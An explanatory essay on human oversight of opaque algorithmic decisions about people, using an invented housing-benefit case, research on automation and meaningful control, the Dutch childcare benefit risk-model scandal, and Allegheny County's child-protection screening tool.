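# Human oversight of opaque AI systems in decisions about people

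## What makes a decision untraceable, and what overseeing it demands

Human oversight of an AI system is the assigned job of monitoring the system and intervening to reduce the harm it does. Public bodies and companies rely on it when they use AI to help decide who gets a benefit, a loan, medical treatment or a visit from an investigator. Many of these systems are opaque, meaning the people who must rely on an output, check it or live with its consequences cannot trace how the system produced it from the input.

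Researchers disagree about how much human oversight helps. An agency often buys an AI system because it expects the system to outperform its staff, and then gives the same staff the job of correcting it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood or severity of harm. A person might achieve that by taking over when the system fails or by catching its errors. In the most demanding version, the person and the system together do better than either would alone. In every version, an organisation has to choose someone for the task and train them.

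### One application for housing benefit

In an invented case, Marta applies to her city for housing benefit. She cleans offices at night for two employers, so her income changes from month to month, and she has moved three times in the past year. She declares all of this correctly. A program trained on thousands of old files, some of which proved fraudulent, gives her application a risk score of 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the city's rules, any application above 0.70 goes to an investigator, and the city pays nothing until the investigation ends. Before an investigator gets the file, it goes to Daniel, a caseworker, whose screen shows the score, a red bar and two buttons.

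Daniel is the reviewer, the person who checks individual outputs before or after they take effect. If he releases the payment despite the score, that is an override. If Marta objects to the freeze to someone who can lift it, that is contestation. Institutional oversight means checking the whole arrangement rather than Marta's file. For example, the city's auditors might pull a thousand files to find out whether the score and the caseworkers perform well.

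Daniel is a human in the loop because nothing happens to Marta's payment until he presses a button. The city could instead let the program freeze payments by itself overnight while Daniel watches a dashboard and releases any that look wrongly frozen. He would then be a human on the loop. Or the city could leave people out of the loop, so nobody looks at a frozen payment unless the applicant complains.

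Having a person "in the loop" is not necessarily the safest of these arrangements. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives two reasons. The person may control one step in a process while the morally weightier steps lie elsewhere, or may have too little information and too few options, like an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on. Daniel controls the last click but has no say over the 0.70 threshold, the choice of old files or the rule that stops payment during an investigation. Any of those probably matters to more applicants than his clicks do.

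### Why Daniel cannot follow the score

Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by a company or state, the observer's lack of technical knowledge, and the nature of machine-learning models at the scale where they become useful.

Each could apply to Marta's case, and each needs a different remedy. Perhaps the vendor treats the model as a trade secret, or the city hides the risk factors so that cheats cannot plan around them. Disclosure would fix that, but it would reveal the vendor's secret or help the cheats. Perhaps the city has published everything and Daniel, who trained as a social worker, cannot read code. Then he needs a course, or a colleague who can read it for him.

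Complexity is harder to overcome. Suppose the program averages the results of 500 decision trees, each of which checks the file against six yes-or-no questions. Marta's score of 0.81 then depends on 3,000 answers. An engineer can recompute the score exactly, so in one sense nothing is hidden from her, but she cannot turn those answers into a reason that Daniel could give Marta or that Marta could dispute.

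Tshilidzi Marwala goes further in *Rational Opacity*, a May 2026 opinion piece published by United Nations University, and describes public decisions that nobody can fully explain, including the engineers. He rightly concedes that human institutions have always been opaque too. If Daniel turned Marta down on a hunch, his reasoning would also be hard to follow. But Marwala argues that people can question a flawed human judgement, appeal it and, with persistence, overturn it, whereas the usual means of redress can't keep up with an algorithm that handles millions of cases a day.

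If a weighted sum of eight factors replaced the 500 trees, the vendor's engineer could understand the weights at a glance. But if the city kept them confidential, Daniel would still see only 0.81 and a red bar, and Marta might not know that a score exists. The system would remain opaque to Daniel, who has to act on the output, and to Marta, who has to live with it. So when an agency says its model is simple and explainable, people still need to find out who can see the explanation.

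A weighted sum of that size is an interpretable model, simple enough for a person to follow its actual computation. A points card is even simpler. Say the city gives three points when declared income differs from the tax record by more than a tenth, two for a missing document and one for a change of address within the year, and investigates anyone who scores four or more. Marta gets one point for her change of address, which Daniel can work out on paper. He can also object that moving house is a poor sign of fraud.

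With the 500 trees, the city would have to rely on a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that someone produces afterwards and that may not match the computation that caused it. One common method is to alter the input and see how the score changes. Suppose engineers rerun Marta's file without her address changes and get 0.66. They then restore the address changes, give her a steady income, and get 0.69. Daniel's screen now lists "address changes" and "irregular income" as the main reasons.

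Daniel is better off than before, because the list gives him something to look into. But it describes how the score shifts when someone makes small changes to Marta's file, not how the trees combine their answers, and another way of changing the file might produce another list. Either of two changes alone would have brought her under the threshold, so there is no fact about which of them "really" caused the flag. Daniel may also read "irregular income" as a finding against her, when it is only a correct description of a night cleaner's wages.

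### What the work takes

Much of what researchers know about supervising machines comes from factories and cockpits. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses operators of process plants, with examples from aircraft. It cites vigilance studies going back to 1950 to support the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Automatic alarms therefore have to watch for rare faults, which leaves open who will notice when the alarms break. Managers sometimes try to force attention by making operators keep a log, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Daniel would probably tick a box on his screen marked "I have reviewed the evidence" with just as little attention.

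Attention is of little use without an understanding of the situation. Bainbridge described operators who came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. This understanding was later called situation awareness, which means knowing what is going on, what it means and where it is heading. Gaube and colleagues treat it as a precondition for any safe handover from machine to person. Daniel needs to understand both Marta's circumstances and the scoring program. Marta's file supplies a good part of the first. For the second, he needs to know what data go in, which kinds of applicant the program tends to misjudge and whether the vendor changed anything last month, but caseworkers seldom have a file with that information.

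The reviewer also needs to form his own judgement to compare with the score, which is difficult because he sees the score first. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes this effect as anchoring. A judge who has seen a high risk score for a defendant becomes more likely to rate the risk as high and to notice information that supports that rating. An agency can make reviewers think about a case for a while before they decide, or withhold the output until they have reached a view. The enforced pause seems to work in part, though it makes people like the system less.

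Anchoring contributes to automation bias, the broader tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other available evidence contradicts it. Daniel could show this bias by sending Marta to the investigator although her payslips match her declaration, or by letting a forged application through because the score was 0.12 and the bar was green. Neither mistake need come from laziness, since, as Sterz and colleagues point out, it is rational to attend to something else when a system is reliable. When nothing bad follows for a while, the lapse becomes what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness".

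Independence alone doesn't solve the problem. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, describes a hypothetical hospital where a program, DocBot, diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and the doctors diagnose 80% correctly. If every case has two possible answers and DocBot and a doctor err independently, they will disagree in 26 of every 100 cases, and the doctor will be right in 8 of those. A doctor who overrode DocBot at every disagreement would lower accuracy from 90% to 80%. She improves on DocBot only if more than half of her overrides are correct. To choose which disagreements to act on, she needs some idea of where DocBot is weak and where she is strong.

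All of this takes time. A chemical plant operator may have seconds to act because the process keeps running. Marta's file can wait as long as the city allows, so time pressure in a benefits office depends largely on how the city staffs it. If Daniel has to clear 80 files in an eight-hour day, he has six minutes for each, which is not long to read a year of payslips from two employers.

### Bainbridge's irony

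Bainbridge's main argument is that people who supervise automated systems lose, over the years, the skills they need to take over. Designers tend to regard operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can. This leaves operators with the tasks that nobody managed to automate, plus the job of watching the rest. Watching gives them no practice, and manual skill fades without use. Knowledge fades too, because people retrieve most easily what they retrieve often, and they build this kind of knowledge only by applying it and seeing whether it worked. Yet operators have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

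An organisation may not notice the decline for some time. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once controlled them by hand, and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills. Daniel may have assessed applications for ten years before the score was introduced, so he knows what a cleaner's payslips look like. His successor will have learned the job with the red bar already on the screen.

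Bainbridge saw a further difficulty that practice cannot remove. When a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, no person can check as it runs that it is following its rules. The supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She called this "an impossible task", because if the organisation installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should settle what is acceptable.

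Her argument needs adjusting for a benefits office. A caseworker operates no physical controls, usually faces no emergency, and can look things up. But the office is worse off in one respect, because caseworkers get less feedback on their mistakes. An operator can see a badly controlled process start to oscillate. When Daniel wrongly sends Marta to an investigator, he may never hear the outcome, so he learns little from the experience.

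Bainbridge proposed that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or failing that practise on a simulator. For Daniel this could mean assessing some applications without a score and later learning what a full inquiry found. She thought the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, might need the most spending on training. She also made what amounts to a case for interpretable models, well before the term was in common use. If a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, she argued, the computer has to reach them by methods, and at a speed, that the person can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. Otherwise someone who disagrees with a result cannot trace the steps to find where the disagreement starts.

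### Tracking and tracing

So far the demands have applied to Daniel. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start instead from the whole arrangement of people, machines and rules. They were writing about autonomous weapons, where diplomats and campaigners had agreed that "meaningful human control" was necessary but not on what it meant.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. The theory holds that a person controls an action when the process that produces it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia, for example, may see a neighbour in trouble on the street and recognise a strong reason to help, but still be unable to go out. That person lacks the relevant kind of control because the process governing the behaviour does not respond to the reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend "the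 process" to include the machines through which people act, and derive two necessary conditions for control.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. It draws on an idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, that if the facts had been different, the response would have been different too. An image classifier illustrates how a system can fail this condition. It seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies very well, but most of the wolf photographs had snow in them, and the classifier was responding to the snow. It would therefore label a husky in a snowfield as a wolf.

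Marta's case resembles that of the husky classified as a wolf because there was snow in the picture. The city investigates people because some of them make false statements. A score that tracked this reason would be high if an application contained a false statement and low if it did not, for salaried clerks and night cleaners alike. Marta's score would have been 0.81 whether or not she told the truth. Perhaps past investigators looked hardest at people with irregular incomes, and so found most of their fraud there, and the program reproduced their focus.

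Opacity does not rule out tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say explicitly that probabilistic machine learning can qualify, because tracking depends on how the system responds across circumstances. But they require that someone be able to demonstrate and verify this responsiveness. A critic can spot the snow by reading a points card, but to find it in 500 trees the city has to run tests, which cover only the kinds of applicant somebody thought to include.

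Tracking also doesn't make a system good. If the city council had quietly wanted to discourage poor tenants from claiming, a score that flagged them for irregular incomes might have tracked the council's reasons very well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can track bad reasons. In their view, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon has control over it and is culpable because of that control. Their account leaves open whose reasons a system ought to track, which is a moral and political question.

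The tracing condition is about people, not about retracing a computation. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position both to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to see that others may rightly hold them answerable for it. The condition is harder to meet because the same person must do both. For example, the vendor's data scientist might know that the score works badly for shift workers but assume that caseworkers catch those cases, while Daniel knows that his name is on the decision but believes the score detects false statements. Neither of them satisfies the condition, because neither has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility.

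A person can also be responsible for an outcome because of an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of the crash and still be to blame, because he chose to drink. The head of the benefits office never saw Marta's file, but she may likewise be responsible for the frozen payment because she signed the contract without asking how the program handles irregular incomes.

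### Four conditions for the reviewer

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an individual oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions. They must have causal power, meaning the ability to change the system or its effects. They must have epistemic access, meaning sufficient knowledge of the situation and of what an intervention would do. They need self-control, which is the ability to decide on a course of action and carry it out. They also need fitting intentions, which means they must want to reduce the risk. According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility.

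Daniel has a button to override the system, which appears to give him causal power. But suppose every override goes to a supervisor's queue and reverts to "investigate" unless someone approves it within the hour, and nobody ever does. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option, because the person seems to have influence but can't change the outcome.

His epistemic access is poor for the reasons already given. A longer explanation on the screen would solve only part of the problem, because he would also need to know what the inputs mean. For example, the 3 in "Address instability: 3" might be the number of times a person moved, or the number of ways one street name was spelled in the records.

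Sterz and colleagues worry that self-control can fail through exhaustion or when work is so dull that a normal person's thoughts wander. By the sixtieth red bar of the day, Daniel may fully intend to read the payslips and not manage it.

A reviewer's intentions can be wrong without being malicious. If the office ranks caseworkers by the number of files they close, Daniel has a reason, unrelated to Marta's case, to agree with the score. Rules meant to improve oversight can also encourage agreement. Having to justify a decision tends to make people more careful, but Sterz and colleagues warn that a reviewer who must report each override may let a wrong output stand if he doubts he could defend overriding it. A city that wanted written reasons could ask for them both when Daniel confirms a score and when he overrides one.

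The four conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that they do not settle how much is enough. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) says in a checklist on human intervention in automated decisions that processing likely to put people's rights at high risk needs more formal and robust oversight, and that lighter arrangements may be enough elsewhere. That seems sensible, but the risk is still hard to judge, since a frozen housing payment that is a small sum to the city could lead to Marta's eviction.

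A system can satisfy one account and fail the other. If Daniel has a working override, good information and a manageable caseload, and wants to be fair, he meets all four conditions for the files in front of him. The score may still track irregular income instead of false statements. Daniel would struggle to discover this, because he sees one application at a time and cannot tell that night workers make up most of his red bars. Gaube and colleagues assign that kind of discovery to what they call systemic oversight, where people look at results in bulk over days or weeks and can have the model retrained or the task redesigned. Conversely, the city might have a director who understands the program thoroughly and accepts the blame for it, and a score that tracks false statements fairly well, while Daniel's button does nothing. The tracking and tracing conditions could then hold, but if the score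 gets Marta's file wrong, her reviewer still cannot help her.

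## The Dutch childcare benefit model: caseworkers given a score without reasons

Dutch caseworkers who checked childcare benefit claims between 2013 and 2019 had even less information than Daniel. A risk model selected files for them, and they could not see why it had selected a particular parent. The model gave every claim a score, but according to the finance ministry, the caseworkers did not see the score either.

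The caseworkers worked for Toeslagen, the benefits division of the Dutch tax authority. The authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The model contributed to the scandal, along with a harsh recovery law, investigations of whole groups of parents, and courts that let the law stand.

### How the model picked claims

The Dutch state reimburses part of what parents spend on childcare, from a third for high earners to 96% for some of the poorest. It pays in advance and settles up afterwards, so a parent who gets the estimate wrong can owe a large sum. The director of Toeslagen told investigators that the model's purpose was to catch such mistakes early.

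Officials were also worried about fraud. A criminal group had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. Toeslagen described the model as a tool for supervision, but Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) treats it as fraud detection.

The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) published the most detailed account of the model's workings, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, in July 2020. Each month, before payments went out, Toeslagen ran new claims and changes to existing ones through the model, which used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and daycare. Each indicator added or subtracted points, and the total became a risk score between 0 and 1. The finance ministry told parliament in a letter that the other indicators included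 income, benefit debts, and whether the applicant had a partner (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2.

One indicator was whether the parent had Dutch citizenship. On the May 2018 scorecard, not being Dutch could add eight points, and being Dutch could take one away. The indicator could not produce a high score by itself. A second nationality made no difference, so a parent with both Dutch and Turkish nationality counted as Dutch. The ministry explained that Toeslagen had included the indicator partly because of the Bulgarian fraud and partly because staff found more mistakes in claims from people without Dutch nationality, who sometimes struggled with the application. Those mistakes are at least as good a reason to help these people with the form as to raise their risk scores.

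The highest-scoring claims went to caseworkers, and the rest went through automatically. Toeslagen told the data protection authority that caseworkers received the top 100, and that in principle they checked everything above 0.8. The ministry said the number depended on how many staff were free. Its later analysis of the outcomes, *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* (2022), counts about 26,000 reviews of childcare claims from 2014 to 2019, or roughly 360 a month, so caseworkers must often have received well over 100.

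### Learning from earlier checks

Toeslagen's staff trained the model on thousands of claims that caseworkers had already judged correct or incorrect. The more a new claim resembled the incorrect ones, the higher it scored. At first the examples came mainly from manual checks. Later they also included claims that the model had selected, so the results of past enforcement influenced whom the office checked next.

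Checking one group more often need not mislead a model that is also trained on the claims found to be correct. Suppose one claim in ten contains a mistake, among Dutch and non-Dutch parents alike, and officials check 500 non-Dutch parents and 50 Dutch ones. They will find about 50 mistakes in the first group and 5 in the second. Counting only the mistakes would make non-Dutch parents look like the problem, but a model trained on the correct claims as well would find the same 10% rate in both groups.

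It does go wrong if officials check the two groups differently. They might pick non-Dutch parents from tip-offs, or record a missing document as a mistake for a non-Dutch parent but phone a Dutch parent to ask for it. The recorded error rates would then differ even if the parents were equally careful, and the model would send more non-Dutch parents to be checked in the same way.

Some of the Dutch labels were probably wrong in this way. The Ministerie van Financiën acknowledged that when parents did not send documents, or Toeslagen failed to record them properly, caseworkers wrongly adjusted the benefit. If such a file went into the training data as an incorrect claim, the model learned partly from Toeslagen's poor filing.

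Toeslagen also added randomly chosen claims to the training examples, and citizenship counted for less as the model took in more correct claims from non-Dutch parents. In October 2018, Toeslagen dropped the citizenship indicator from the childcare model because it no longer helped predict mistakes. So the feedback did not make the model harsher towards non-Dutch parents every year. But by its own account, Toeslagen had used the indicator for five years by then, and the ministry could not rule out that the model had been biased.

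### What a caseworker could do with a file

A caseworker who received a selected claim had to check whether it met the legal requirements. The caseworker could look up the parent's details, including nationality, and could phone or write to the parent, or ask them to come to the office. The tax authority told Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that the employee "does not know why the system selects a case".

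A good reason to hide a score is that reviewers who see one first tend to move their own judgement towards it, as Sterz and colleagues noted. But Toeslagen's system listed these files as "high risk", so the selection was itself a signal. A caseworker who saw that label would have had reason to be suspicious without knowing what to look for. Hiding the score also works best if someone later compares the caseworker's judgement with the model's and tells both the caseworker and the engineers what they got wrong. The ministry's 2022 analysis listed regular feedback of this kind among the lessons for future models.

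Suppose a single mother on a low income gets a high score, and the factor that contributed most is that her daycare is 12 kilometres from her home. A caseworker who knew this could ask her about it, and she might settle the matter by explaining that the daycare is next door to her job. Without the reason, the caseworker has to check the whole claim. If everything seems to be in order, the suspicion may still be right, because the caseworker didn't know what to look for and could have missed it. The caseworker also has a good chance of finding some fault, such as a missing signature on the daycare contract, that may have nothing to do with the high score.

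The mother could not defend herself against the suspicion either. According to Amnesty International, parents who asked what was wrong with their claims often got no answer. The model's lack of reasons can't account for every such case, because a caseworker who stopped a benefit over a missing document knew which document it was.

Amnesty International calls the model a black box, which is accurate for the caseworkers, who saw a score without reasons. But the training produced a scorecard, and the data protection authority obtained eight of them. *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* cautions that the indicators worked in combination and changed often, so nobody can isolate any one indicator's effect on a score. Even so, Toeslagen could probably have shown caseworkers which indicators had added the most points. In Burrell's terms, much of the opacity came from withholding information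 rather than from complexity.

### The recovery law, the group investigations and the courts

Until the end of 2019, Toeslagen applied the benefit law strictly. In a letter to parliament, Ministerie van Financiën (2022) explained that a caseworker could stop a childcare benefit and reclaim it if information was missing or if the parent had not paid a small part of their own contribution. For instance, a mother who had received €12,000 and still owed the daycare €200 might have to repay all of it.

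Amnesty International reports that officials assumed intent or gross negligence, without checking, when a parent whom Toeslagen had labelled a fraudster had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000. The parent then lost the usual option of repaying the debt in instalments. Poorer families were more exposed to these rules because they had received more benefit. According to Amnesty International, the tax authority also had an incentive to keep reclaiming money, because it had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself.

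The strict law also defeated the model's stated purpose. Toeslagen wanted to catch mistakes early so that parents would avoid large repayments, but the finance ministry conceded that the checks often led to large repayments, because a parent could lose the whole benefit over a small mistake.

The group investigations began with a separate team, known by its Dutch initials CAF, which the tax authority set up in 2013 to pursue people who organised fraud for others. The team mostly looked at childcare agencies. A tip about inconsistencies in an agency's hours could lead officials to collect data on the parents who used the agency, including their nationalities. In one case described by Amnesty International, a warning about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led to an investigation of all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

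The tax authority said that the model did not choose these cases. But officials sometimes checked whether many of the parents involved had high scores. A score that was higher partly because a parent wasn't Dutch could therefore look like independent evidence against a group that officials already suspected. Toeslagen also used the scores to help select addresses for joint inspections with other agencies, and in its own inquiries into people whose names had come up in work on terrorist financing.

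Judges could have softened the law, but the Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. It then ruled that Toeslagen could take the circumstances into account and reclaim only part of the money. Before that ruling, a parent who challenged a demand for full repayment in court had little chance of winning, whether or not a model had picked the claim.

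### Which harms belong to the model

The model most clearly affected who came under scrutiny. The ministry compared the childcare claims that the model selected and caseworkers reviewed with those of all recipients.

| Childcare benefit, 2015–2019 | Selected for review | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Has Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
| Applicant's average yearly income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
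| Average number of children | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Average distance from home to childcare | 1.4 km | 0.8 km |
| Median age of citizen service number | 2 years | 28 years |

The last row refers to an indicator that Toeslagen used to estimate how long someone had lived in the Netherlands. The model would therefore still have had information related to origin if the citizenship question had been removed. The ministry argues that demographics explain part of the pattern, because people on low incomes receive the largest benefits and so risk the largest repayments. That is a fair point, but the analysis doesn't show how often the selected parents had made mistakes, so we cannot tell from it how much of the gap was justified.

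The ministry also found that a selected parent would probably still have been in the top group if one characteristic had been different. So for most individual parents, nobody can say that nationality caused the selection. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens did not need to show that nationality had caused it. It called the indicator discriminatory because Toeslagen treated people differently by nationality without an objective justification. Foreign parents qualify for the benefit if they live in the country lawfully, and the model contained no indicator for lawful residence.

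Selected parents had to wait for money even if the caseworker found nothing wrong. New applicants waited a month or more for their first payment, sometimes several months. Parents who already received the benefit kept getting the old amount but had to wait for any increase. The delay could seriously harm parents who needed the money to keep a daycare place and needed the daycare to keep a job.

The model can't account for all the harm or all the victims. Taking away a family's whole benefit over a missing signature was not the model's doing, and neither was refusing payment plans. By June 2021 about 42,000 parents had come forward, compared with about 26,000 childcare reviews from 2014 to 2019. Not everyone who came forward had necessarily been wronged, and the records for 2013 are incomplete. But even if every review had ended in a false accusation, many of these parents must have got into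 trouble some other way.

The model's bias did the most damage in combination with the law's harsh penalties for small mistakes. The model made single parents on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality more likely to be checked, which under the Dutch rules also made them more likely to be ruined financially. The bias would have mattered less if a small mistake had led only to a phone call.

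### What managers, regulators and parliament knew

The deputy national ombudsman gave the first warning in 2013, the year the model started, when he questioned the citizenship indicator. After Toeslagen explained its rules, he concluded that they were not discriminatory in design but could be in effect. He described the risk well, and a comparison of the selected parents with everyone else could have tested it.

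For years, Toeslagen's managers evaluated the model's technical performance, the handling of cases and the returns, but Ministerie van Financiën admitted that they thought too little about the model's purpose and overall results. Staff began to examine these in 2018, but a proper examination came only in late 2019, when an outside advisory committee asked who had the 1,000 highest scores. By then Toeslagen was about to stop using the model because it needed the caseworkers for a backlog of objections and complaints. In July 2020 it dropped the model permanently because it had not described the privacy risks well enough to satisfy data protection law.

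In April 2017 the data protection authority received a tip that Toeslagen was recording dual nationalities and might be using nationality to select people for checks. When the data protection authority asked about this, the tax authority replied in July 2017 that it held no such records and did not select on nationality. In April 2019 the director of Toeslagen said that this answer had been wrong or incomplete. Further questions followed in July 2019, and Ministerie van Financiën's *Uw inlichtingenverzoek inzake Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2019) answered them in September with an apology for the delay. The ombudsman had opened an inquiry into the risk profiles in February 2018 and dropped it that December.

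The authority's 2020 report found that the records of dual nationality were unlawful, but also that the model did not use second nationalities, so having another passport did not raise a Dutch parent's score. News coverage sometimes conflated these two findings. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reported that more than 1.4 million people still had a dual nationality on file in May 2018, and that this affected their chances of getting the benefit.

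In November 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the finance minister a total of €2.75 million (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). In April 2022 it imposed a further fine of €3.7 million over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters (DutchNews.nl, *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist*, 2022).

Parliament struggled to find out what had happened even after the cabinet had fallen. In November 2021 the Socialist MP Leijten complained that journalists kept getting new information before MPs did, according to the record of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house. The ministry then sent more than seventy documents. In December 2021 it told MPs that Toeslagen had not used the model in the group investigations, but in April 2022, after questions from the press, it admitted that officials had added the scores to the files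 of those investigations. In 2023 it told parliament that it had since hired the accountancy firm PwC to trace where else the scores had gone (Ministerie van Financiën, 2023).

Members of parliament were poorly informed, but they also shared responsibility for what happened to parents. In December 2020, a first parliamentary committee called the treatment of parents an unprecedented injustice. In February 2024, a second inquiry, by the Parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening, concluded that the government, parliament and the courts had all been blind to people and to the law. The broadcaster EO reported that the inquiry held the lower house jointly responsible because it had passed bad laws that produced the harsh fraud policy. Toeslagen could not have fixed those laws by having better reviewers.

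### Compensation and reform

After the first inquiry, the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. By June 2021, about 19,000 parents had received the money. Amnesty International objected that the scheme offered nothing specifically for discrimination by the model, and in April 2022 the ministry was still considering whether it owed people compensation for that discrimination. Redress was still unfinished in 2026, when the cabinet included a state secretary responsible for it.

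Toeslagen also tried out a successor to the model, which it decided in September 2021 to test on 500 rent benefit claims. Officials chose its indicators from experience, such as a rent that changes three times in quick succession, which may mean that the applicant doesn't know which figure to enter. The successor did not learn from old cases, and its indicators had no changing weights. The caseworker knew why a claim had been selected and told the applicant. This directly addressed the lack of reasons, though fixed rules can also single out the wrong people if officials choose them badly. The city of Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer learning model instead.

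Other reforms targeted the institutions. The government developed a human rights assessment for algorithms and decided to set up an inspectorate for the tax, benefits and customs services. Several public bodies were experimenting with algorithm registers in 2021, and a national register opened in December 2022 as a public website where government organisations describe the algorithms they use. No law required them to list their systems at the time.

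A register would have helped only partly in this case. Journalists and lawyers would have learned years earlier that Toeslagen scored people on citizenship if there had been an honest entry in 2013. But agencies write their own entries, and in 2017 the tax authority gave the regulator a wrong answer when asked directly about this. A register entry also describes a system in general, so a caseworker could not have used it to find out why a particular mother had a high score.

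The underlying problems seem to persist at the tax authority. In October 2025 the digital rights group Bits of Freedom discussed a review by the data protection authority in *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service*. The news site Follow the Money had reported that the regulator considered more than fifty of the tax authority's algorithms illegal. The tax authority called this exaggerated, because the regulator's letter only questioned whether they complied with the law. The regulator was not satisfied with the justification for these algorithms five years after its report on the benefit model. Amnesty International (2026) still counts Dutch social fraud detection among its examples of state risk profiling. The EU's AI Act will add duties for systems of this kind.

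Parliament is still asking questions. In January 2025, two MPs pressed the government to make a last attempt to reconstruct how the model came about (DG Toeslagen, 2025). In March 2026, a parliamentary committee had to remind ministers of their promise to report every year on the inquiry's recommendations, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's note to the state secretary, *Reactie verzoek VC SZW over voortgangsrapportage aanbevelingen PEFD*.

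## Child-protection screening in Allegheny County: workers who overrode wrong scores

Child-protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also receive a risk score without reasons. Unlike the Dutch caseworkers, they see the score itself, and they often know things about a family that aren't in any database. For about a year and a half after the county introduced its tool in August 2016, a technical fault caused it to show some wrong scores. Workers followed the wrong scores less often than the correct ones, whereas laboratory experiments have mostly found that reviewers miss a model's errors.

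### From a phone call to a score

A teacher or relative phones the county's hotline to report suspected abuse or neglect. A call worker takes down the details, searches the county's records and recommends whether to "screen in" the call, which means sending someone to investigate the family. A supervisor makes the final decision. The law requires an investigation for some allegations, such as sexual abuse, so the score can only affect decisions about other calls.

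The county has far more records than anyone can read for each call. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported more than 640 million entries on about a million people, covering jail, public benefits, mental health care and much else. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool condenses the entries on everyone named in a call into one number.

The first version of the screening tool, in use until late 2018, contained two models. One estimated how likely the county was to remove a child from home within two years if it investigated. The other estimated how likely someone was to report the child again within two years if it didn't. Each estimate became a score from 1 to 20, and workers saw the highest score any child in the family received from either model. In an example from *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), one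 sibling scores 1 for a new report and 15 for removal, the other scores 10 and 3, and the worker sees a 15.

Scores up to 9 count as low risk, 10 to 14 as medium, and 15 or more as high. If any child's removal score reaches 18, the screen shows a message that the investigation is mandatory, although a supervisor can still screen the call out after documenting the reasons. Only the removal model triggers this message. If a family's score of 20 comes only from the other model, which predicts new reports, the worker can screen the call out without special approval.

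Cheng and colleagues report that call workers made their recommendation before they ran the tool. This order should limit anchoring, but it did not prevent it altogether. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed a worker who said the score had never changed their recommendation, then switched from no investigation to an investigation after seeing a high score.

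Allegheny County published a good deal about the model, including the weighted variables, which are in an appendix to its methodology report *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). But the worker's screen showed only the score or the mandatory message. Kawakami and colleagues explain that the tool's designers and administrators deliberately told staff little, because workers who knew the inputs might enter data to get the score they wanted. As with the Dutch model, the opacity came mainly from withholding information.

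### The fault that displayed wrong scores

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines whether workers could recognise and override wrong scores. Deliberately showing them false scores for real children would have been unethical, but the fault had already exposed them to such scores.

When the tool looked up a family's history, some database queries wrongly returned zero, so a mother with three earlier reports, for example, might be scored as if she had none. The researchers compared the score on the worker's screen with the score the model later produced from corrected inputs. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were wrong by enough to add or remove the mandatory message.

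The study covered calls from January 2015 to December 2017, so it included a period before the tool was in use. The researchers left out calls that had no score, calls that the law required the county to investigate, and calls about families already under investigation. That left 11,802 calls, which produced 27,575 records because one call can concern several children.

The workers did take the tool into account. They screened in about 45% of calls both before and after its launch, probably because the county investigates as many as its staff can handle, but they chose different calls after the launch. Among families whose correct score called for the mandatory message, the share they screened in rose from 58% to 71%.

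Workers did not blindly follow the displayed score, which would have given families with the same score the same chance of an investigation, whether or not the score was right. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. When the correct score called for an investigation, workers screened in roughly the same share of families whatever score they saw, even if the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

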